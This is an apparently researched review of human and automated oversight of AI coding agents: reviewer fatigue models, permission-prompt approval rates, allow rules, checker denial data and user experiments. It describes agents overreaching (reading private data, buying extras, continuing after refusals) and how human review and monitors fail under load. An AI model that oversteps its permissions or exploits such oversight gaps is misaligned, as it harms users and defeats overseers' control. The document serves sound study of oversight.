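The person who approves an over-broad cloud role saves a few seconds, but the company may lose its account. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference in stakes. A worker decides whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result, and the model scores the outcome separately for the worker and the employer.

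In the paper's illustrative numbers, success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the worker's effort counts 30% as much for the employer as for the worker. The employer would therefore want checks that take up to about six times as much effort as the worker would find worthwhile. This gap arises even though the worker in the model is unbiased and knows exactly how reliable the AI is. The model also predicts that a small difference in skill at spotting errors can move a worker from checking to not checking at all.

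### How long to look

Reviewers also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error after time $V$ is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If a missed error costs $c$ and repairing a found one costs $R$, the best checking time for an AI with error rate $q$ is

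$$V^* = \kappa \ln(q/q^\dagger), \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

When the error rate is below $q^\dagger$, the best choice is not to check.

In the permission example, we can set $R$ to zero, since denying an action takes almost no time. If finding 80% of dangers takes 20 seconds, $q^\dagger$ is about 1 in 580. Only 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, so the reviewer should approve everything unread. If finding 80% takes 5 seconds, $q^\dagger$ drops to about 1 in 2,300 and checking becomes worthwhile. The best check then lasts only 2.6 seconds and finds 57% of the dangers, so a perfectly rational reviewer would let the other 43% through.

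In Lijo's model, the share of outputs with an undetected error equals $q^\dagger$ as long as $q$ stays above $q^\dagger$. If the AI improves within this range, the reviewer checks less, by just enough to cancel the gain in safety. Quicker checks and higher stakes do reduce the errors that get through.

All this assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. Lijo calculates how much time a reviewer loses by misjudging it when $\kappa$ is 5 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Someone who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 once the missed errors are counted. Someone who underrates the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes per task.

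Lijo also tested whether an AI reviewer would behave this way. It checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. The prompt stated what lookups and missed errors cost, so the result is weak evidence about people. But a developer who tells an automated checker that an agent is reliable could get the same effect.

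### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account on 731 people in five online experiments. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

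| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted route or none, in small, medium and large mazes | Lower with a route in large mazes; no clear difference in the others |
| 2 | 340, half from study 1 | Route highlighted, or written as "left, up, right..." | Higher with the written route in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, mostly from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the route made a mistake | Zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
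| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | Not measured; people gave up more for easier explanations and in harder mazes |

The pattern mostly fits the account. Tracing a highlighted route saves little work over solving a small maze, so the highlighting made no difference there, but it saves a lot of work in a large maze. The written route contained the same information but took a lot of work to follow, and people who had it overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the highlighted route did not help in medium mazes. The zero in study 3 comes from only 15 people, and a route that changes colour at the wall makes it almost explicit that the AI is wrong.

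These explanations also made mistakes unusually easy to find, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. A mistaken rationale for allowing a cloud role lacks such an obvious flaw, and a reader may need to look up the role's permissions to find the mistake. The participants were paid crowdworkers with little at stake, and some of them enjoyed the puzzles.

Later evidence on stakes is less favourable. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. Johnson promised one group a larger bonus with a stricter accuracy target and told them that the disease was life-threatening. That group took longer to decide but accepted wrong advice more often, and was no more accurate.

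The difference may be that extra effort was more useful in the maze. A person who works harder at a maze can find the wall, but Johnson's participants had a recommendation without an explanation and often no sure way to settle a doubtful picture. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI when they can't confirm their own judgement. In the inequality, the higher stakes raised $L$ and $t$ but not $s$. The study had only 52 participants, so this is tentative, but it is a reason not to expect warnings about serious consequences to make up for missing evidence.

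Whether people check also depends on what others do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who are influenced by whether their peers check. In the simulation, making checking easier did not prevent widespread overreliance, because users were still inclined to copy others. Making checks visible to colleagues worked better. Experience also matters, as users of AI tools in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) saw less value in checking after repeated successes.

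### A reviewer whose attention runs out

So far each prompt has stood alone. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse with every prompt beyond a certain number. An automated checker gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big),$$

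where $\ell$ is the number of prompts so far and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 prompts, half of them by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions bypass the reviewer, but it also tires the reviewer sooner. Turan simulated this trade-off with a language model's risk scores for 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block.

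| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, cutting the prompts from 125 to 80 would let the reviewer stop about 12 more dangerous actions. Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, didn't fit the equation to anyone's behaviour, and says that the curve follows directly from the assumption. Experiments with people find that catch rates fall over a session, but they don't confirm these numbers.

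Extra prompts do harm here because the checker's scores are informative. The extra prompts are for lower-scoring actions, which are mostly harmless, and they use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous action arrives. With the same equation but a checker that picked actions at random, more prompts would on average mean more catches, because the simulated reviewer always catches at least one danger in five. The harm also depends on a reviewer answering live prompts being unable to choose their order. An administrator can read a log from the highest score down and lose no catches by reading further.

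The 64% figure doesn't predict results in a real setting, because Turan deliberately made two-thirds of the actions dangerous. The model also assumes that reviewers make no errors at first and don't recover during breaks. Turan took the idea from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026). In that paper, the simulated person improves over the first few cases before declining, so a reviewer who gets too few prompts could also do badly.

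Counting prompts is a crude way to manage attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person and finds that the best policy can involve more questions, for instance if agents can withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves. It recommends penalizing each question for the attention it uses.

### Whether human review can keep up

A company can double its number of agents in a day, but it can't add experienced reviewers that quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the resulting situation, in which agents act faster than people can review and scrutiny declines long before anything visibly fails. A person spending 20 seconds on each of the 720 actions that Codex's automated checker reviewed in OpenAI's snapshot would have needed four hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak,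 2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 production pull requests a week. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy more than five people full-time.

Jarmak argues that as code takes less effort to produce, verifying it becomes a larger share of the work unless verification gets easier too. She concludes that verifying must take less effort than accepting uncritically. Taken literally, that is nearly impossible, because accepting takes one click. Under the cost-benefit account, the loss a check prevents only has to outweigh the effort of checking. Her practical advice is sound, though. For example, an agent might change how a program retries failed requests, with a rationale claiming that the new delay prevents overload. A reviewer can do more with the maximum number of attempts, the list of errors that trigger a retry, and a test that runs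 the code through a failure and a recovery. The rationale helps the reviewer find the claims, and the test can prove one of them wrong. Some checks, however, need an expert or access that the reviewer doesn't have.

For the rest, Jarmak would have people review only the cases that automated monitors flag. She cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which reviewing only flagged cases raised the catch rate by about 15% compared with reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even that rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers would see at least ten false alarms for every real danger.

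*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that reviewing agents makes people worse at reviewing them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it and lose track of the system's state, so they are least prepared when something rare goes wrong. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgement. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that invite still less scrutiny.

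In the cost-benefit account, losing skill also weakens the reason to check. If a reviewer's chance of spotting a danger fell from 80% to 40%, a check in the original example would be worth 2.9 seconds instead of 5.8. Since the check takes 5 seconds, the reviewer would have reason to stop checking, and their remaining skill would fade faster.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the reply that better explanations will solve this. They say that explanations are necessary, but that using them requires the very skills that are fading, and that an explanation can be wrong or anchor the reviewer on the agent's answer. No screen design can relieve exhaustion after a long session or supply missing expertise. The evidence for lasting skill loss is still thin. It comes largely from other kinds of automation, early studies of tasks such as essay writing, and developers' own accounts. The training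 loop is a possibility that nobody has measured in the field.

Their remedies keep human review but change how reviewers work. Reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Organisations would also plant known errors and respond to misses with rest or retraining. Planted errors measure attention and also give reviewers a personal reason to check. If 1 prompt in 100 were a test and missing it led to ten minutes of retraining, each check would be worth about 4.8 seconds more to the reviewer, even if someone else bore the loss from every real danger.

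## What users of coding agents approve, reject and say

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%, so the share users reject had fallen from 7% to 3%.

The rise might mean that people became less careful, or that the agent improved and proposed fewer things worth rejecting. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so a change of method could also account for some of it. Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands they always approve, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because it takes easy approvals out of the count and should push the rate down.

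Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how few actions a careful person would reject. A model graded nearly a million tool calls from agents built by Anthropic's customers, and judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. The sample includes harmless lookups that would never trigger a prompt in Claude Code, so the share among prompts is presumably higher. Still, a 97% approval rate alone can't establish Anthropic's suggestion that many people click without reading. Better evidence comes from showing people a dangerous command, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

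### Rejected plans and other corrections

Claude Code can also present a plan of the whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes the contrast with permission prompts as a sign that people examine plans more closely. One could also infer that people read carefully when they have enough context, since a plan provides far more of it than a one-line command.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because plans and prompts differ in too many other ways. Users see a plan just after describing the task, but a prompt often arrives after they have moved on to something else. A task may have one plan and dozens of prompts. A bad plan can waste an afternoon, while most single commands matter very little. Users can also reject a plan that contains nothing dangerous, for example because they want a smaller change, and lose only a minute or two.

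The reasons people give for stepping in fit this reading. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the user had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. The five causes Anthropic lists don't include danger. The largest groups were users supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%) and users stopping an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

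Session logs show how often people object to an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Based on a language model's classification of their messages, they pushed back on its output in about 46% of turns by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure.

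These users pushed back about as often when the agent had written virtually all of the committed code as when people had written it themselves, but their objections may not have caught many dangers. An automated scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent-written changes, compared with 0.12 in the human-written ones. Security flaws are harder for users to notice than broken features because they usually have no visible symptoms.

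People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be right, but the higher interruption rate doesn't prove closer attention, because people who have turned off the prompts have more reason to interrupt. Interrupting also does little to prevent damage from a command that deletes a database in less than a second.

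### Rules that remove the prompt

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts with "python". A Python program can do almost anything the user can do on the computer, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent.

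Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half let the agent run almost any code without asking; otherwise, about a quarter do. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

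Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the safety checks off.

Rules in published settings are much less permissive. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent configurations in public code repositories and found broad permissions of this kind in 67 (2.5%). Among the 533 configurations that included hooks or a settings file, the share was 12.6%. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure because public repositories usually leave out the personal settings on a user's machine. People may also be more careful with rules they share with others.

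Kapner and colleagues had to correct their count. Their scanner had classed blanket permission for `find`, a file-search command, as dangerous because `find` can launch other programs, but Claude Code's documentation says that such a rule doesn't cover that use. Researchers who study these rules made this mistake, so users who write them in a hurry could too.

Allow rules limit what better explanations can achieve, since even a perfectly clear prompt can't help a user whose settings stop it from appearing.

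### What the automated checkers denied

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. Codex then continued in a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

The snapshot is useful evidence about workload, although Trębacz and colleagues say the ratios depend on the task and settings. It doesn't show how safe the decisions were, because it doesn't record how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or how many of the seven denied were harmless.

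A similar problem affects the 99.1% approval rate that OpenAI reports for requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues tested whether the checker would inconvenience users by comparing its decisions with requests that users had approved in March 2026. This test treats the users' approvals as correct. If users had approved some dangerous requests without reading them, then some of the checker's denials were correct and some of its approvals repeated the users' mistakes. OpenAI measured safety with synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The checker denied 90.3% of the synthetic overreaches.

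Denial rates also depend on whether the company counts actions or sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article about three Anthropic customers, reports that roughly 10% of the sessions one team at the software company Gusto analysed contained a denial. A session can contain many actions. If each had 150, OpenAI's rate of seven denials per 10,000 actions would also produce a denial in about one session in ten.

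One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that when the checker intervened, "it made sense and explained why". But a user might react the same way to a convincing rationale for a mistaken block. The same engineer turns auto mode off and verifies each tool call by hand when a session can change production systems.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared what went wrong under manual approval and under auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session separately from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

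Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions were real work rather than a staged test, so the result deserves some weight. But Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, and the gap has several other possible explanations.

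The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic gives no totals that would rule this out.

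Auto mode was also optional at the time. If other users, like the Gusto engineer, switched to manual approval for production work, the manual sessions would include more of the tasks that could cause serious harm.

Allow rules also complicate the comparison. In a manual session, a rule that allows Python commands can let a destructive script run without a prompt, while auto mode suspends such rules. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no person reviewed. That would still favour auto mode, but it would not be evidence that people judge prompts badly.

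The grading may also have favoured auto mode. Anthropic's engineers found that when auto mode's checker wrongly allowed an action, it had usually misjudged whether the user had consented. The grading model had to make a similar judgement about how explicitly the user had asked for the action. If it made the same mistakes, it would have classed some of the checker's errors as harm the user had requested.

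### Comments on finished code

Agents' work often gets another review when the code is finished. OpenAI trained a version of Codex to comment on proposed code changes, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they let this tool miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. People bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, they argue, however good it is technically. They therefore want comments that score highly on

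$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where the terms marked $C$ are the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking the comment, and the damage a false alarm does. The inequality for permission prompts was similar but left out false alarms.

Suppose checking a comment takes three minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. If a bug would take an hour to fix later, a comment about it is worthwhile if it has at least a 13% chance of being right. For a ten-minute fix, the chance has to be at least 54%. A comment about a typo that would save two minutes is not worthwhile even if it is certain to be correct.

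The tool raised fewer false alarms and caught more critical faults when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it had only the changed lines. During training, automated graders check a model's code and no person has to read each alarm, so OpenAI accepts graders that are too sensitive. It makes the finished tool more restrained to save people's attention.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. The rate was 53% for changes written by people and 46% for changes generated entirely by Codex. These rates are not directly comparable to the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts, because the tool comments only when it has found a possible fault, while a permission prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong. The tool commented on only 36% of the Codex-generated changes.

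An author may act on a comment without checking that it is correct. Codex often helped make the correction, so some authors may have accepted both the comment and the fix without much thought. Others may have ignored correct comments because the fault didn't matter to them. OpenAI also reports that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but it gives no figures.

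Because the tool does not report doubtful faults, a review with no comments is weaker evidence that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful with permission prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, which is not a significant difference. But developers who inspected diffs reported reviewing four of the seven types of action more closely, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

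Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems.

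### What practitioners say they look at

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from agents. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to find out how common the interviewees' habits were. The survey's permission questions went to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure if they had noticed it.

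Of those 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. Some said they focus on one detail, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

Asked about permissions in general, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention. At least 22% of respondents therefore said they pay close attention to permissions but didn't say they read the requests carefully. They may have meant that they concentrate on the risky ones, since 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect.

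Many also try to follow the agent's work outside the prompts. In the full survey, 73.9% said they review its changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its displayed reasoning or its logs. But 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it too closely turned a user of AI into a maintainer of AI. A written rationale for every action would draw on the same limited attention.

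Most of the interviewees' uncertainty was about things they couldn't see. They could judge the agent's output but often didn't know how it chose its actions, why it asked for permission at some points and not others, or what happened to their data. One couldn't tell what instructions an agent had given its helper agents. Another found individual permission messages clear but lost track of what the agent was doing once permission checks were off. In the survey, 62.6% said they doubted whether agents really do what they claim, though 73.0% claimed to fully understand what agents do. By contrast, almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, perhaps because they noticed the gaps only when they had to explain the process aloud.

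### What makes them refuse

| Respondents' answer | Request or condition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | Request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
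| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

People could apply some of these standards just by reading the prompt, but a command like `python3 setup.py` doesn't show whether the script reads personal files. Salerno and colleagues also found that people care whether they can undo an action, and suggest that prompts show this along with the recovery method.

The survey answers describe what people believe they would do, which may differ from what their settings permit. Someone who says they would never let an agent read their passwords may have a rule that allows every Python command, and a Python script can read any password file the user can open. The survey and Anthropic's usage data cover different people, so nobody can calculate how many people have both that objection and such a rule. But only 22.4% of the survey respondents said they refuse blanket permissions.

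Users also can't always tell whether an agent has respected a refusal. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee didn't know whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out an entire approach. For example, an agent told "don't read my password file" could still look for the password elsewhere, so the user also needs a way to say "don't do anything that needs my password."

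### How time pressure changes scrutiny

In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people don't always notice or admit such a change. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

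Deadlines make users less careful about what they approve. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described generating the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading any of it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Salerno and colleagues' survey didn't measure the effect of deadlines separately. Wu and colleagues found that half of their respondents sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

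These accounts show how developers could go wrong by predicting a user's decisions from past ones. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. A system that learned from the interviewee with the three-hour deadline might wrongly predict that this person would approve anything.

### What they want agents to show

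Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it can access. Fewer asked for more transparency about its activity in general (47.7%) or for a view of the files and other resources it had used (45.8%). One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing everywhere the agent had been. Another wanted clearer risk levels and separate permission settings for each project.

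People may not use all the transparency they ask for. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit agents' actions, although some may lack a convenient way to do so. The wording of the question also affects how much transparency people seem to want. Salerno and colleagues offered a list of possible improvements, which makes it easy to choose an audit log. Wu and colleagues asked developers to name in their own words the one thing they would fix or add. Of the 97 usable answers, 60% were about getting the work right, and 13% were about agents that show what they are doing, ask instead of guessing, or communicate candidly. That second group of concerns came up in 35% of 175 answers when Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant an agent more autonomy.

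## Experiments in which people approve or block an agent's actions

To find out how many dangerous actions people stop, an experimenter can plant one among ordinary ones and count.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's checker.

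The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands a tester approved and that testers blocked only six that the checker allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
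| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their catches had been unrelated to the checker's. The commands that the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few hard ones that many testers saw could account for the difference. Running a command only if both the tester and the checker approved it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

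The 800 commands also matter because Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts after three blocks in a row. If users answered those prompts as the testers did, they would approve 85% of the dangerous commands that the checker had just stopped. They might be more careful after several blocks, especially if the prompt explained what was wrong. The study doesn't show whether they would be, because it compared people's decisions with the checker's and didn't compare prompts with and without an explanation.

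Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. The decline fits Turan's model of a reviewer whose attention runs out, but Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything at first, whereas about five in six of these testers missed the command even early in a session. Showing people fewer prompts could therefore prevent only a small share of these misses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates also come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been working faster or on other tasks.

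The testers had less reason to check than most users do. They weren't working on their own projects, and deleting a folder in a test environment harms nobody. In the cost-benefit account, the loss $L$ was close to zero, so approving actions without reading them was a sensible way to get through the session. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may check more carefully than they would at home. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate for a developer whose own database is at risk.

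Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker rejected in this study, so the testers' sensitivity ($d'$) can only be roughly estimated. It would be about 0.8 if they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject. The volunteers who saw the barest screen tested by Hossain and colleagues had a sensitivity of about 1.3, but half of the requests they reviewed were malicious.

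### Asking a person without saying why

Yan tested a setup in which an automated checker picks out doubtful actions and a person decides whether to allow them. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which involved sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. Eleven actions were part of the task, and the other seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

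Some participants approved or denied each action. For others, a model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to escalate to the participant. The rest wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Condition | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when shown |
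|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model escalated some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model escalated all seven overreaches and only three legitimate actions, which were moving a promotional email to the trash, booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Participants knew from the instructions that the assistant would handle whatever it judged to fit the request and ask when it was unsure, so a prompt was itself a sign that the action might be an overreach. Seven of the ten prompts should have been refused, compared with seven of 18 for people who were asked about every action.

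People still blocked no more overreach. The gap between 53.9% and 59.6% is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that escalation made them more suspicious. They spent about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 for people who answered all 18, so they didn't simply click faster. (The escalated actions may also have needed more thought.)

The prompts described each action in the same neutral words in every condition and included no explanation of why the assistant was asking. Yan's experiment therefore tested escalation without a rationale. The travel insurance prompt could have included "You asked for a ride to the airport, not for insurance", but nobody knows whether that would have changed the answers.

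There is reason to doubt that it would have changed many, because "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" is easy to understand and participants knew what they had asked for. Some may have approved the insurance because they liked the idea. The rates for each action suggest that people distinguished between the actions.

| Overreach | Approved when asked about everything | Approved when the model escalated | Approved under own rules |
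|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Almost no one objected to the assistant's call to the airport. The call counts as overreach because the task didn't include it, but calling to confirm a flight does little harm. Excluding the call lowers approval to 32%, 40% and 61% in the three conditions, so the pattern doesn't depend on it.

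Other approvals are harder to explain as personal preference. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted an assistant to treat eight example actions. Those who wrote their own rules received 56 prompts about a kind of overreach that they themselves had said the assistant should never commit. They approved 24 of these, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. They may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case, or they may have been going along with the assistant. Yan didn't collect their reasons. Either way, surveys that ask people what they would never allow may not predict what they will approve.

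### Why people's own rules protected them less

People who set rules in advance were the worst protected because they mostly chose "ask me first", which left them to decide on each action later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose to be asked, although every such action in the simulated day was an overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Their choice was reasonable, since they couldn't have known this in advance.

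People usually approved the overreaches they were asked about. Of the 245 overreaches in this condition, the rules blocked 31 and automatically allowed 15. People were asked to decide on the other 199 and approved 133. About nine in ten of the overreaches that went ahead therefore had a person's explicit approval.

The 66.8% approval rate isn't directly comparable with the rates in the other conditions, because people saw a prompt only if their own rule called for one. Someone who had chosen "never" for private messages couldn't approve a request to read them. But this selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Of all overreaches, including those the rules settled without a prompt, 60.4% went ahead for people with their own rules, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about everything. After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those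 asked about everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those whose prompts came from the model. Only the first difference remained significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons.

Assignment to conditions also wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited more people for the own-rules condition after the initial sample left it short. The initial randomised sample had only 16 people in that condition, but the gaps there were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the late recruits didn't create the result.

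The reason people approved more under their own rules is unclear. They may have felt that the rules already covered the risk, or that a prompt they had asked for was a formality. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three conditions, and those with the weakest protection didn't report reliably less control than the others.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

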